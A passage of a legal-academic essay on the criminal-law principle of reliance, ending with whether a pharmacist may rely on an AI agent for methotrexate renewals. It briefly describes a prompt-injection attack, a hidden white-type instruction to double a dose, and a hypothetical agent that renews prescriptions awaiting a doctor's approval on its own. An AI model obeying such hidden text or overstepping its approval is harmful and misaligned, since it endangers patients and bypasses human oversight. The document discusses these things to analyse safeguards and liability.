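Horizontal reliance applies only to risks that fall entirely within one person's field. Suppose the anaesthetist supplies pure oxygen while the surgeon uses a hot instrument near the patient's face. Each method may be sound by itself, but together they can start a fire. Neither doctor may simply rely on the other to prevent it, so they have to talk to each other.

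The division is vertical if one person works under another, as a nurse does under a surgeon. The superior must select a suitable person, instruct them and monitor their work. If the chief pharmacist had given the repeat prescriptions to a newly qualified colleague instead of an AI agent, she would have had to check that he was qualified, explain how the pharmacy handles drugs such as methotrexate and when he should ask for help, and check samples of his work, more of them at first.

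These duties fit the rule that people answer only for their own conduct. The task was originally the superior's. She decided to hand it over, chose who would do it and determined what he knew about it, so a mistake in any of these decisions is her own. An anaesthetist has no such duties towards the surgeon he works with, because he did not choose her, cannot give her orders and already has reason to think her competent because of her specialist training.

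A superior who has done all this may rely on the subordinate again. Monitoring does not require constant watching. For example, a surgeon asks after an operation whether all the instruments and swabs are accounted for, and the nurse says yes without having counted them again. If a swab is still inside the patient, the nurse was careless, but the surgeon was entitled to rely on the answer because she carried out her check and had no reason to doubt the nurse.

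Some tasks cannot be delegated. The BDA (2007) accepts that an anaesthetist may delegate to qualified staff who are not doctors, but it excludes any step that requires a doctor's own knowledge and skill. It takes this limit from a 1975 decision of the Federal Court of Justice.

### Where reliance ends

Reliance ends when there are concrete signs that the other person is not taking care. The general knowledge that some drivers run red lights is not enough. Hefendehl's lecture notes on negligence, *Fahrlässigkeitsdelikte* (2023), give the example of a driver outside a football stadium on match day, who must expect a crowd of fans to cross on red. A posted warning can also count. In OGH (1964), Austria's Supreme Court held that a driver who passes a hazard sign for a junction with a minor road may not simply trust that others will give way.

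Reliance on some people is unjustified even when they show no particular sign of misconduct. A driver must always expect a small child to run into the road, even if the child is standing still. The same applies to others who visibly cannot take proper care, for instance because of great age, disability or drink. But a driver who could not have recognised the problem may still rely on the other person.

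A person's own breach of duty can also rule out reliance. Austria's Supreme Court held in OGH (1962) that justified trust in other road users does not excuse one's own offences or carelessness. In OGH (1972), it applied this to drivers who fail to give way to a car they can see. They cannot argue that they would not have had to wait if the other car had been driven properly.

This limit applies only if the person's own breach contributed to the accident. Hefendehl describes a driver with the right of way who crosses a junction at 80 km/h where the speed limit is 70, and collides with someone who should have waited. She may still invoke the principle if the other driver could have seen her in time despite her speed and the accident was due only to his failure to wait.

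Finally, some people have a special duty to guard against the mistakes or crimes of others. Superiors are the standard example. According to Kızılırmak, people of equal rank normally need not monitor each other, but must do so in some hazardous activities. A safety rule can also create this kind of duty. Puppe points out that a hotel must keep its escape routes clear in case of fire, whatever the cause, so its operator could not have used the landlord's defence that the fire was arson.

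The same reasoning applied to a gun collector who kept his weapons and ammunition in an unlocked cabinet. His son, who had broken off treatment for a mental illness, took a pistol and killed fifteen people and himself. Hefendehl reports the prevailing view that the deaths are attributable to the father as well, because the legal duty to lock guns away is partly meant to prevent deliberate crimes by others.

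### A driver leaving town

A Bavarian case that Puppe analyses shows how these limits work together. A woman drove at 85 km/h or more through the last stretch of a town, where the limit was 50. Just beyond the town sign, an elderly man was about to cross the road. She saw him while still in the town, but accelerated further after passing the sign. He stepped out without looking her way, and she could no longer avoid hitting him. He died, and Bavaria's highest court upheld her conviction.

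Motorists may generally trust a pedestrian at the roadside to look before crossing, and the driver had no special duty to supervise this one. She would not have been entitled to rely on him if she could have recognised his age, but the court accepted that she could not have recognised it.

On the driver's own speeding, the court held that only those who obey the traffic rules may invoke the principle, and that she should have expected the man to misjudge her speed. Puppe rejects both arguments. The man never looked at the car, so he cannot have misjudged its speed. The driver had broken the speed limit earlier, inside the town, but her speed beyond the sign was lawful. A careless person may not rely on others to make up for her carelessness, but she does not forfeit her right to rely on them in future. The court itself had rejected the argument that she would not have reached the spot at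 that moment if she had kept to the limit.

Puppe is right about this. The court's rule treats reliance as a reward for good behaviour. Bautista Pizarro also criticises this idea, because it amounts to liability for results. A better argument for the conviction would have been that a man about to step into the road without looking is himself a concrete sign of danger. That argument would depend on whether the driver could have seen in time what the man was doing.

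### A dentist and an anaesthetist

The Federal Court of Justice dealt with the limits of reliance between doctors in BGH (2025). An 18-year-old man with badly decayed teeth was terrified of dental treatment, so a dentist arranged to treat him under general anaesthetic in her practice. She expected the dental work to take about six hours. The anaesthetist, whom she considered very experienced, brought a device that measured oxygen in the blood, but no ECG, ventilator or capnometer, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. He also had no trained assistant. By 2 p.m. at the latest he had stopped keeping regular records, because his form was full and he had no other with him. After eight and a half hours the patient's oxygen level fell, and he died that evening from fluid in his lungs.

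The Hamburg regional court convicted the anaesthetist of causing bodily injury resulting in death. It acquitted the dentist because she had not realised that the anaesthetist's equipment fell below the minimum standard, and in the court's view this was not so obvious that she should have noticed.

The dentist and the anaesthetist were specialists in different fields working under a horizontal division of labour, so she could in principle rely on him without checking his work. She was not his superior, and he was not visibly incapable. The deciding question was whether there were concrete signs that should have made her doubt him. The Federal Court of Justice set aside her acquittal and ordered a new trial. According to the headnote of the published report, a doctor may rely on a colleague only while there are no recognisable grounds for serious doubt, and such grounds may exist if an anaesthetist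 works without an ECG, a capnometer, a ventilator and an assistant during dental treatment lasting several hours.

The two courts differed over how much a professional must notice outside her own field. A dentist need not know how to read a capnometer, but one who offers treatment under general anaesthetic can perhaps be expected to know that it is unusual for a man to work alone for eight hours with a single monitor.

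Even if she should have noticed, the prosecution would have to show that the patient would have survived if she had taken proper care. The regional court could not establish whether a capnometer would have prevented his death. The dentist's lawyers could use that doubt, but the prosecution has a good reply. If she had objected, the anaesthetist could not have produced the missing equipment on the spot, so the treatment would probably not have gone ahead that day.

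### Why people may rely on each other

German scholars have defended the principle in several ways. Stratenwerth and others base it on responsibility. Because each person answers for their own conduct, nobody has to plan around someone else's wrongdoing. Other scholars weigh the interests involved and argue that traffic, surgery and much else could not function if everyone had to check everyone else. Still others argue from experience that people may rely on good conduct because it is more likely than misconduct. These arguments usually lead to the same result.

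Puppe bases reliance on responsibility, so drivers may trust others to behave correctly even if experience shows that many of them break the rules. At a junction where most drivers ignore the stop sign, a driver with priority may therefore drive on, because the others are all adults who ought to stop. If reliance depended on what is likely, she would have to expect them to pull out. However, the football fans are also responsible adults, and the driver outside the stadium has to expect them to cross on red.

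The positions are reversed for a sensible nine-year-old who has waited at the same kerb every morning for a year. She will very probably wait today, but on the responsibility view the driver may not rely on her waiting, because she is not yet fully responsible for her conduct.

A visibly drunk anaesthetist is a harder case for that view. He is to blame for drinking before work, so it seems to allow the surgeon to carry on operating, which no court would accept. Bautista Pizarro makes the related objection that if the principle rested on responsibility alone, it would always be valid to trust responsible people.

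Unlike the other two arguments, the argument from cooperation does not justify relying on someone when a check is very easy. Suppose a surgeon can confirm in two seconds which knee to operate on by looking at the chart. Her assistant is responsible and almost always right, so both of the other arguments would justify relying on him without looking. But the check would not make surgery impractical, so cooperation does not require her to skip it. The doctors' duty to check whether a colleague's information is plausible fits the cooperation argument best.

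Bautista Pizarro tries to combine the legal expectation with the facts. She argues that a free society must let people act on the expectation that others will use their freedom carefully, but that this expectation needs some factual basis at the moment of acting. Her account fits the decided cases better than any of the three arguments alone. General statistics about bad drivers do not defeat the expectation, but a drunk colleague or a missing ventilator does. Her account does not specify exactly how strong the factual basis must be, and the courts in the dentist's case disagreed on that point.

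### England and the United States

English and American criminal lawyers have no established name for this principle. They ask what a reasonable person would have done, and reasonable people often rely on others. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, an English civil case from the 1980s, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. He asked a more senior doctor to check it, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal found that the junior doctor had done what he should by asking for the check.

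English criminal courts can consider reliance when deciding whether negligence was gross. In *R v Prentice* (1993), two junior doctors injected a cancer drug into a boy's spine instead of a vein, and he died. The doctor who gave the injection believed the other was supervising the whole procedure, but the other thought he was supervising only the use of the needle. The Court of Appeal quashed their manslaughter convictions because the judge had not let the jury properly consider such excuses.

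American civil law sometimes comes very close to the German rule. Under California's standard jury instructions, people may expect others to use reasonable care and obey the law, unless they know or should know that a particular person will not. In a criminal trial under the *Model Penal Code*, justified reliance would make it hard for the prosecution to prove a gross deviation from reasonable care.

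The outcomes differ when carelessness by others is common. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), a civil case about a bus that hit a pedestrian, Lord Uthwatt said that drivers may not assume that other road users will take reasonable care. They need not expect every kind of folly, but they must allow for the common kinds. The Reichsgericht demanded something similar in 1925. The difference seldom matters for manslaughter, which requires gross negligence, but it could matter for the English offence of causing death by careless driving, which does not require it.

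American law can also be much stricter with superiors. In *United States v. Park* (1975), inspectors had found rats in the food warehouses of a supermarket chain. Its president, Park, said he had left the problem to dependable subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under the federal food and drug law, which allows courts to punish managers who had the power to prevent a violation, without proof that they were personally careless. Park had received a warning about another warehouse, so a German court might also have held that he could no longer rely on his staff. Without that warning, a German court would have had to acquit him if he had selected, instructed and monitored his staff properly. An American court could still have convicted him unless he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

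## Whether the principle of reliance can cover a machine

If the chief pharmacist had given the repeat prescriptions to a qualified colleague, explained the work and checked samples of it, she could have relied on him. A wrong dose of methotrexate would have been his mistake, not hers. But she gave the work to an AI agent, and it is unsettled whether the principle of reliance still applies.

Accounts of the present law differ. Janneke de Snaijer, whose thesis project on this question is announced in the University of Basel's *Trust in Human-Robot-Interaction*, finds that no Swiss statute or judgment clearly applies the principle to robots or clearly rules it out, and that so far it has protected only trust in people. Kızılırmak reports that in Germany the principle already covers conventional vehicles and, within limits, the cooperation between a driver and an automated system. Sabine Gless,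 who supervised de Snaijer's project, expects the debate to continue for many years and discusses it in an essay on medical AI in the collection by Baur, Gächter and colleagues (2024), *Entwicklungen im Medizinrecht*. Spilgies (2026) lists six monographs on machines and criminal law since 2021, including Monika Simmler's 2025 book on responsibility when people and machines work together.

Whether the principle of reliance covers machines affects what a court will ask. A surgeon may trust a specialist anaesthetist from their first day together, so the court looks for a concrete sign that should have made her doubt him. If the same rule covered machines, a deployer who never tested her agent but noticed nothing wrong would be safe from liability. Otherwise, the court would ask what she did to find out how reliable the agent was.

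### Trust in people who can answer for themselves

Gless sets out the argument that people trust each other partly because each knows they may be prosecuted for failing in their duty, so nobody can place the same trust in an AI system, which cannot be threatened with prosecution. For example, a nurse who tells the surgeon that all the swabs are accounted for knows that she may be prosecuted if one is missing. Under the rule in a Swiss textbook Gless discusses, everyone may assume that their fellow citizens will do their duty, which does not cover an AI system because it is not a citizen.

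Fateh-Moghadam writes more bluntly that the principle does not let anyone rely on a learning AI system, because it is not a responsible person. He calls it a source of danger, a description he takes from a 1987 Bavarian judgment about animals, which are not governed by reason and are generally unpredictable. Anyone who has such a source of danger in their sphere of control must protect others from it.

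A distinction that Fateh-Moghadam takes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann can strengthen this argument. A normative expectation is one that people keep even when someone disappoints it. When a driver runs a red light, everyone else still expects drivers to stop, and the law blames the one who did not. A cognitive expectation is one that people correct when it turns out to be wrong. When a car's brakes fail, its owner stops expecting them to work and has them repaired. The principle of reliance protects normative expectations, which is why general statistics about bad drivers do not defeat it. Expectations about a machine, however, can rest only on statistics and on how it was built.

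Extending the principle to machines might also leave nobody to blame. If the chief pharmacist could rely on the agent as she relies on a colleague, responsibility would pass from her to the agent, which cannot bear it. De Snaijer cites this responsibility gap as one reason the principle does not yet apply to robots in Swiss law.

This position follows naturally from the view that reliance between people rests on responsibility, but that view does not rule out all reliance on a machine. A driver may rely on a pedestrian whose confusion she could not have recognised. If he steps into the road and dies, she is not guilty and he could not help it, so nobody is held responsible for the death. The law therefore already allows some reliance on people who are not responsible for their actions. The driver, however, reasonably took the pedestrian for a responsible adult, and nobody makes that mistake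 about prescription software. The chief pharmacist therefore may not trust the agent on the ground that it has a duty to be careful, though she might still be entitled to trust it on some other ground.

One argument for extending the principle to machines starts from the view that reliance serves cooperation. Gless discusses Brigitte Tag, who bases the principle on this kind of weighing of interests. Gless argues that if Tag is right, the principle should also cover an AI system that does part of a socially useful job. Gless adds that it would seem unfair to deny doctors this protection because the machine cannot be held liable, which is not the doctors' doing. But she does not find this reasoning compelling.

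The comparison with animals does not settle the matter either. Classing a robot as a source of danger establishes who must control it, but not how closely, which is a question about the duty of care. Fateh-Moghadam himself requires the operator of a care robot to keep checking that it works properly and to react if it develops badly. He treats it as an open question how far the operator may delegate care to a system that nobody watches while it works.

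### Distrust until certification

De Snaijer would extend the principle of reliance, but only to robots that a competent authority has certified as safe. She argues that no surgeon can do everything alone, so the law has to permit delegation, and that good medical practice will require surgeons to use robots where they give patients better treatment. Yet on her reading of Swiss law, a surgeon has to supervise everything the robot does and is liable for almost any injury it causes. A surgeon who avoids the robot and does worse by hand may also be liable.

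Her examples differ in how much they leave to the surgeon. DaVinci, a robot used mainly in urology and gynaecology, makes no decisions. The surgeon moves its instruments with joysticks and pedals, and de Snaijer treats its arms as an extension of the surgeon's hands. She considers it appropriate to hold the surgeon fully responsible. She cites a doctor's estimate that a surgeon needs at least 15 operations at the console to become familiar with the robot and another 50 to operate it correctly. A surgeon who has not mastered the technology risks liability for negligent undertaking.

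The other two robots do part of the work themselves. STAR stitches soft tissue, using cameras and sensors to react when the tissue moves. In 60% of cases it needs no human help with the stitching, and it is slower than a surgeon but gets better results. CARLO cuts bone with a laser after the surgeon gives it instructions, and uses sensors to check that the operation is going smoothly. With such robots, the surgeon has to plan the operation correctly, watch the robot and be ready to step in. If the robot cuts away healthy tissue and no careful surgeon could have regained control in time, the surgeon is not negligent even under current law. De Snaijer objects to a duty to question every small movement, because hospitals use these robots to gain precision and save time.

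Under her proposal, a principle of mistrust applies until the robot is certified. A surgeon who uses a robot in a trial therefore carries more responsibility, just as people who work with a newcomer have to take more care. After certification, the surgeon may trust the robot unless there are concrete signs of a problem, but must still go through the whole operating plan and tell the patient about the risks. If a skilled surgeon notices a defect in a DaVinci robot, the surgeon has to intervene, no matter how long such robots have been in use.

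De Snaijer gives the CE mark, which allows a product onto the market in Switzerland and the European Union, as an example of a suitable certificate. For surgical robots, an independent body must issue the certificate, and the manufacturer must keep checking the product once it is on the market. She acknowledges that the law does not yet accept the CE mark as a sufficient basis for the surgeon's trust.

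The proposal fits some of the reasons for reliance between people fairly well. A robot's certificate, roughly like an anaesthetist's specialist training, gives the surgeon a reason to expect good work before she has seen any. Bautista Pizarro requires this kind of factual basis. Certification also makes cooperation possible, since no surgeon could run her own safety trial on every machine in the room.

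But a certified robot still cannot be held responsible for its mistakes, whereas an anaesthetist can lose their specialist qualification or go to prison. If this difference is a good reason not to apply the principle of reliance before certification, it is an equally good reason afterwards. The manufacturer might be held responsible instead, but de Snaijer considers the manufacturer's liability only where the robot malfunctions.

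If the certificate alone justified trust, there would also be little room for distrust. De Snaijer says that a robot needs the certificate before surgeons may use it in a Swiss operating theatre, so outside trials they could trust almost every robot they work with. She seems to want more than a certificate, because she also makes trust depend on whether the robot's reliability has become established in practice, and says that humans may step back once it is clear that robots work more accurately than the average professional. A certificate together with a good record is a better test than a certificate alone, but it brings her proposal close to the ordinary duty of care, under which a certificate is one piece of evidence among several.

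De Snaijer confines her main argument to robots that still depend on human commands and do not fully learn for themselves. She also excludes software that does not physically interact with the world, so an agent that only wrote prescriptions would not count as a robot. In her conclusion, however, she suggests that a surgeon should arguably be able to rely even on an unpredictable learning robot if it has a CE mark. Her argument does not support this, because the certificate is a reason for trust only if somebody examined how the robot behaves, and that examination did not cover any behaviour the robot has learned since.

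### Trusting equipment without the principle

The third position is that the law can allow reliance on a machine without treating it as a colleague. Kızılırmak observes that a driver may check her tyres before a journey, but that inspecting the engine and brakes every day would be incompatible with ordinary life. At some point she has to assume that the parts work. On this view, the only rule needed is that a person may trust equipment if a conscientious person in her place would have trusted it, given what she knew about its testing, maintenance and past performance.

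Medicine already works this way. Gless points out that doctors use many devices, such as an operating table that adjusts its temperature to the patient's body, that their medical training does not equip them to understand in detail. The law expects them to understand such a device only as well as people familiar with scientific and technical methods can be expected to. Schäfer's test for negligence, as Schiemann describes it, is likewise based on a comparison of error rates and on reasonable precautions. It does not require a presumption that the machine will behave properly.

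Eric Hilgendorf, a German criminal lawyer whom Kızılırmak discusses, would extend the principle of reliance to systems such as self-driving cars, assuming that they follow the rules and have suitable technical safeguards. The protection would no longer apply if there were clear signs of a malfunction. A court unfamiliar with the principle would probably consider the same factors.

A case that Kızılırmak takes from the legal literature makes the name look even less important. A driver in fog turns right because his navigation device tells him to, and drives into a river, where he and his passenger drown. Kızılırmak holds that drivers must verify a device's instructions before acting on them. The same should hold if the wrong directions come from a passenger or a misprint on a paper map. A driver in fog may not follow directions without checking them just because a responsible adult gave them,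 and looking at the road takes little effort.

Kızılırmak considers it reasonable to rely on a system that has always worked properly, particularly if it performs at least as well as people. Still, he finds it difficult to apply the principle of reliance to this trust, because in the present transitional phase people have an express duty to verify that such systems work. He also asks where an extension would stop, since a principle that covered self-driving cars might also have to cover chatbots, website cookies and a barrier that opens when someone scans a card.

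Gless reaches a similar result while keeping the principle. She expects doctors to go on giving patients their diagnoses for the foreseeable future, so she compares the AI system to a subordinate rather than an equal specialist. Users may rely on it only if they select it carefully, adjust it to its task and monitor it. A chief pharmacist who had done all this would also have met the ordinary duty of care, so if the agent counts as a subordinate, the dispute over the principle is mostly about what to call her defence.

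Treating the agent as an equal specialist would let the chief pharmacist trust it without having tested it. None of the justifications for reliance between people supports that. The agent has no responsibility of its own, and without tests the pharmacist has no experience of it to rely on. Cooperation does not require untested trust either, because testing an agent once before it writes 73,000 renewals a year hardly interferes with the work.

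So the ordinary duty of care seems the better basis. It lets the chief pharmacist rely on the agent where she has good evidence, and courts need not first decide whether software can be a partner in a division of labour. It also fits the rule that people answer only for their own conduct, because courts would judge her by what she did.

Requiring deployers to show that they took reasonable care leaves them uncertain, because they will learn whether their tests were good enough only after somebody has been hurt, from judges who already know the outcome. De Snaijer's proposal would avoid this, since a surgeon who can point to a certificate knows before the operation that she may trust the robot. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by fixing the required tests in advance for particular uses. For a machine that does one job in a predictable way, a certificate could then provide most of the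 justification for relying on it.

### Agents without a fixed task

A surgical robot like CARLO has a narrow job, and an independent body has examined it for that job. Suppose the hospital instead uses a general-purpose language-model agent that can read the pharmacy's email, open patient records and send orders to the packing machine. Staff use it for whatever needs doing, including repeat prescriptions, although nobody has certified it for medical work.

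Suppose also that the developer replaces the model every two weeks. At 200 renewals a day, each version writes 2,800 of them. Suppose earlier versions made one dangerous error in every 20,000 renewals on average, and a new version makes one in every 2,000. The new version is ten times as dangerous, but there is still about a one-in-four chance that it will make no dangerous errors before it is replaced. A good record is a reason to trust the agent only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old ones. In terms of Gless's model, the chief pharmacist gets a new subordinate every two weeks under the same name, and her duty to select carefully arises again each time.

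Open-ended tasks can also take an agent outside the conditions it was tested for. Suppose somebody asks the agent to clear a backlog of unanswered messages, including renewal requests that are waiting for a doctor's reply. The agent finds that it has access to the packing machine and renews the prescriptions itself. It may have passed every test on ordinary renewals, but nobody tested it on this. Certification depends on a system's operating domain, meaning the conditions for which it was designed and tested, and a general-purpose agent often has no clear one. The Swiss rule that a medical device must not endanger patients, for example, applies to the device when used as intended.

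Reliance between people is also limited in this way. A surgeon, for example, may trust an anaesthetist only with the risks of anaesthesia. But she knows roughly from his training where his field ends, and he would probably object if she asked him to work outside it. The agent may be excellent at summarising a patient's record but bad at noticing that a request needs a doctor. Its performance on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another, unless somebody has tested both.

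What the agent reads can also mislead it. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it may mistake one for the other. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in an email or a document, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, someone might send the pharmacy a letter containing an instruction in white type to double a certain patient's dose. A human pharmacist can fall for a forged prescription, but he would find an order in the middle of a patient's letter strange.

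The precautions the chief pharmacist must take depend on how likely misuse is. Prompt injection is a well-known weakness of such agents, and anyone can write to the pharmacy. If she let the agent act on unfiltered mail with no safeguard between it and the packing machine, she could argue, like the landlord with the rubbish by his stairs, that she was entitled to rely on strangers not to commit crimes, but her argument would be much weaker than his. General trust in the agent, or in a certificate that did not consider such attacks, would not strengthen it.

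Under De Snaijer's rule, the principle of mistrust applies to this agent without a certificate. If that means checking every step, nobody could let the agent work on its own. That restriction may be right for renewing methotrexate, but it is harder to defend for a hospital that has tested the agent thoroughly on common blood pressure tablets and found that it makes fewer and milder errors than the hospital's pharmacists. Schäfer's test could allow that use even without a certificate.

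The ordinary duty of care works better because it does not depend on whether the agent as a whole is trustworthy. The chief pharmacist may have good grounds to trust one version of the agent with one kind of renewal, based on records that outsiders cannot alter, and no grounds to trust it with anything else. She can also make the agent more like a certified device by keeping a tested version in use, limiting its access to the records it needs for renewals, and having ordinary software reject every other order. The evidence from her tests will then apply to what the agent does on Monday.

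### Harm for which nobody answers

If the chief pharmacist chose, tested and monitored the agent with care, and the developer took every reasonable precaution, but the agent poisons a patient anyway, nobody is guilty of a crime. This is so whether we say that she could rely on the agent, that she took due care or that the risk was permitted. Likewise, nobody is guilty when a fatal accident happens at a well-run chemical plant.

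The responsibility gap is therefore a strong objection to extending the principle of reliance to machines only where reliance would excuse a deployer who was in fact careless, for example one who did no testing. Gless worries about this when she rejects a "carte blanche" for doctors who use technology to get rid of their responsibility. But if a deployer was not careless, the lack of anybody else to punish cannot make her so, and a court that convicted her to close the gap would be punishing her without first finding fault.

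Victims' interests still matter, and one way to protect them is to compensate them whether or not anyone was at fault. Fateh-Moghadam describes strict civil liability for manufacturers or operators as a promising solution in the civil law debate. It makes those who profit from the technology pay for its accidents, instead of leaving the loss with the victims. It also gives them a reason to consider how much they use the technology, as well as how carefully. A hospital that has to pay for every poisoning has a reason to keep the agent away from methotrexate, even if no court would call its use careless.

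Another answer is to punish the machine. Lisa Möllenbeck questions the usual rejection of this idea in a 2025 doctoral thesis. According to Schiemann (2026), in *Lisa Möllenbeck*, she considers the machine's responsibility only where no natural person is criminally responsible, which is where the gap lies. Gless notes that Swiss law already punishes companies, so criminal liability for something other than a human is conceivable. But a company, unlike an AI system, acts through people, who can understand a threat of punishment. Fateh-Moghadam also fears that a criminal law for robots would hide people's part in what their systems do, and so protect the public less.

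Other proposals would have courts hold several careless contributors jointly liable, or make more use of corporate punishment. These measures would help where an organisation was careless even though no single employee clearly was, but not where everyone did what the law could reasonably require.

### An offence of marketing unsafe systems

Hilgendorf has proposed a new offence of putting dangerous products on the market without adequate safeguards. Under his proposal, which Fateh-Moghadam discusses, the developer would be punishable only if somebody was harmed, but the harm would not have to be the developer's fault. German lawyers call this kind of requirement an objective condition of punishability. The German criminal code already has one for brawls, where a participant commits an offence if someone dies or is seriously injured, even if nobody can show who struck the blow.

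The proposal is meant to solve a problem of proof. Suppose the developer sold the pharmacy's agent without testing it properly on unusual dosing schedules. In an ordinary negligence case, the prosecution must show that the patient would have been safe if the developer had tested and retrained the agent. It may be impossible to know what the retrained agent would have prescribed, so the court may have to acquit. Under the new offence, the prosecution would only have to show that the safeguards were inadequate and that the agent hurt somebody.

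Fateh-Moghadam points out that the prosecution would still have to prove something very close to negligence, because it must show which safeguards were missing. It would no longer have to prove that those safeguards would have helped. He objects that courts often face the same difficulty in cases against doctors, and that nobody regards the resulting acquittals as intolerable. Dropping the requirement would move criminal law towards liability without fault. He also thinks that offences that punish merely creating a danger are one-sidedly hostile to innovation, and would accept them only for particular fields. One of his examples is an offence of marketing autonomous care robots without special approval.

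Some of the problem of proof may also have a technical solution. Fateh-Moghadam discusses Yuan's suggestion that computer simulations could make it easier to show what a system would have done if its developers had taken proper care. He suspects that this is too optimistic but thinks it points in the right direction. In the pharmacy case, the difficulty of proof depends on which safeguard was missing. An expert can easily show that a simple dose check would have stopped a daily dose of methotrexate. Showing what a differently trained model would have written is harder, because someone would have to train it and the result might vary between attempts. They would also need the version that made the error as a starting point, and the developer may have deleted it.

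The offence would not close the responsibility gap. Neither a developer whose safeguards were adequate nor the careful pharmacist would commit it, so still nobody would be criminally liable for the patient poisoned by a residual error. It would mainly help against careless developers whom prosecutors cannot convict today because nobody can establish whether care would have prevented the harm. Fateh-Moghadam's comparison with doctors probably understates this problem with opaque systems, since a court usually has a better idea of what a correct treatment would have done than of how another model would have behaved.

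A general offence would be hard to apply to general-purpose agents, however. Their developer doesn't know whether a customer will use them to write advertisements or prescriptions, and safeguards that are adequate for advertisements would be far too weak for methotrexate prescriptions. An offence limited to particular fields, as Fateh-Moghadam prefers, could instead prohibit a specific dangerous use, such as letting an agent issue prescriptions without approval. It could apply to the hospital pharmacy as well as to the developer, and the chief pharmacist would know about it before she switched the agent on.

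## Relying on the developer and on other AI agents

The chief pharmacist is not entitled to trust her agent as she trusts a colleague, but the principle of reliance does apply to the people who designed, tested and sold it. They can be held responsible for their own carelessness, so the principle need not be extended to machines to cover them. She is in much the same position as the doctor in private practice who trusted the diagnosis of a better-equipped hospital. The developer has expertise that she lacks, and she can neither give its staff orders nor repeat their work.

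She relies on the developer's staff to have measured the agent's errors competently and reported them honestly, not on the agent to get a prescription right. Suppose they report one dangerous error in 20,000 renewals, but the true rate is one in 2,000 because they left the difficult drugs out of their test. If she had no reason to doubt the report, and her safeguards would have been adequate had it been accurate, then the staff were careless and she was not.

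### What the developer's care covers

Kızılırmak describes a similar relationship between a company that builds self-driving cars and the supplier of its chips. The company may generally assume that the chips are free of defects if they have passed reasonable tests. It cannot check each one as the supplier would, and may not have the technology to do so. But it breaches its duty of care if it sells the finished car without inspecting anything, and it must inspect more thoroughly when more is at stake.

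A hospital is even less able to examine the inside of a language model. The chief pharmacist may therefore leave its design and training to the developer. She may rely on the developer's test results if they concern the version she uses and the work she gives it. If the instructions limit the agent to adults with stable prescriptions, she may assume there were good reasons for that limit. And if the developer has promised to test every update and announce any change that affects prescribing, she may expect it to keep that promise.

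However, she is still responsible for her own decisions. The developer did not choose to put the agent on repeat prescriptions, connect it to the packing machine or let it work without approval. It also does not know the hospital. Suppose the pharmacy's database keeps dosing intervals such as "once weekly" in a separate comments field, and nobody has set the agent up to read that field. The agent will then turn weekly doses into daily ones, even if the developer's tests were excellent. Only the hospital could have discovered this, by running some old prescriptions through the agent before using it on patients.

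Kızılırmak takes a similar view of a fatal Tesla accident in 2016, in which one factor was a camera Tesla had bought from another company. Both companies had duties, but Tesla was ultimately responsible for testing whether the camera worked properly in its cars. A hospital that connects a purchased agent to its own records and machines has likewise built a combination that nobody else has tested.

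The hospital keeps these duties even if it hires a technician to maintain the agent. In 2008 the German Federal Court of Justice, or BGH, held that a garage employee with authority to give instructions can have a duty of his own to protect people from defects in a vehicle he maintains. By statute, the vehicle's keeper and driver remain primarily responsible for its condition.

If the hospital downloads an open-source agent instead, there may be no developer to rely on, because many volunteers may have written parts of it without agreeing on a division of labour. Kızılırmak therefore sees little scope for reliance here and would require whoever uses the final system to review all of it thoroughly. Nobody can review a large language model that way by reading its files, so the hospital would have to test the agent's behaviour as extensively as a commercial developer would, or not use it.

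### The leather-spray case

A deployer also needs the developer to keep monitoring the product after the sale. Germany has no general offence of selling a defective product, so prosecutors use the ordinary offences of killing and injuring. The leading case is the BGH's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), which concerned a leather spray.

From late 1980, a maker of shoe and leather care products received reports that people had fallen ill after using its sprays. They coughed, shivered and struggled to breathe, and doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. Some needed intensive care. The company reduced and then removed one ingredient, and went back to an earlier supplier for another, but the reports continued. In April 1981 it stopped making and selling some of the sprays, then resumed after a few days because its own laboratory had found nothing.

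At a special meeting on 12 May, the head of the central laboratory told the managing directors that he had no evidence of toxicity and saw no reason for a recall. He proposed better warnings on the cans and an outside investigation. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall only if the investigation revealed a real defect or a demonstrable risk to consumers. More people fell ill. The recall began in September 1983, after federal health authorities intervened.

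The Mainz regional court convicted four managers of negligent injury in up to four early cases each. It also convicted them of dangerous bodily injury, an intentional offence, for 38 injuries after the meeting. Two received suspended prison sentences of 18 months, one received a suspended sentence of a year, and one was fined. The BGH upheld these convictions but acquitted the head of the laboratory, whom the regional court had convicted of aiding the others.

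In 28 of the 38 cases, the can was already in the shops, so only a recall could have prevented the injury. The BGH held that whoever sells a product that endangers people in normal use, contrary to what they may legitimately expect, must try to prevent the harm, even if the original sale was not careless. It rejected the criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann's argument that a producer's responsibility ends once the goods have left its control. The court pointed out that the reports of injuries all reach the producer, and that dealers and customers are most likely to listen to the producer.

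Nobody ever identified the harmful substance, but the court accepted causation because the regional court had ruled out every other explanation. It also rejected a defence of permitted risk, which might cover the occasional faulty can in otherwise sound mass production but not this many injuries. The directors were not entitled to wait for the authorities to demand a recall, and they had to put consumers' health before the company's costs and reputation. The court might have decided differently if the injuries had been trivial and a recall had threatened the company's survival, but leather sprays made up only 6 to 8 per cent of its turnover.

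### Recalling an agent

Suppose three hospitals tell the developer within a month that its agent has changed a weekly dose of methotrexate to a daily one, and its engineers cannot find the cause in the model. Under the leather-spray judgment, the developer may not leave the agent as it is until the cause is found. According to *Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* (Rosenau 2014), a well-founded suspicion is enough to require action, and where injuries are frequent or irreversible, even a remote possibility that the suspicion is right suffices. A producer with official approval may assume that it was allowed to sell the product, but must still monitor it and recall it if necessary.

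The developer can act much faster than the spray company could. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer can block these renewals or restore an older version for every customer at once, so Schünemann's objection has little force. If hospitals run downloaded copies, the developer can at least warn them. The chief pharmacist sees only her own patients, so she may rely on the developer to collect such reports and pass on the warning.

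But the judgment does not fully apply to AI agents. If an agent causes fewer deaths than pharmacists do, withdrawing it may endanger other patients. A company that withdraws a leather spray loses money, and its customers have to find another way to waterproof their shoes. The BGH therefore weighed consumers' health against business interests, not against the health of other people. The methotrexate error is still an easy case, because the developer can block that one drug and let the agent keep handling the others. If the errors followed no pattern, the developer would have to compare the agent with whatever the hospitals would use instead.

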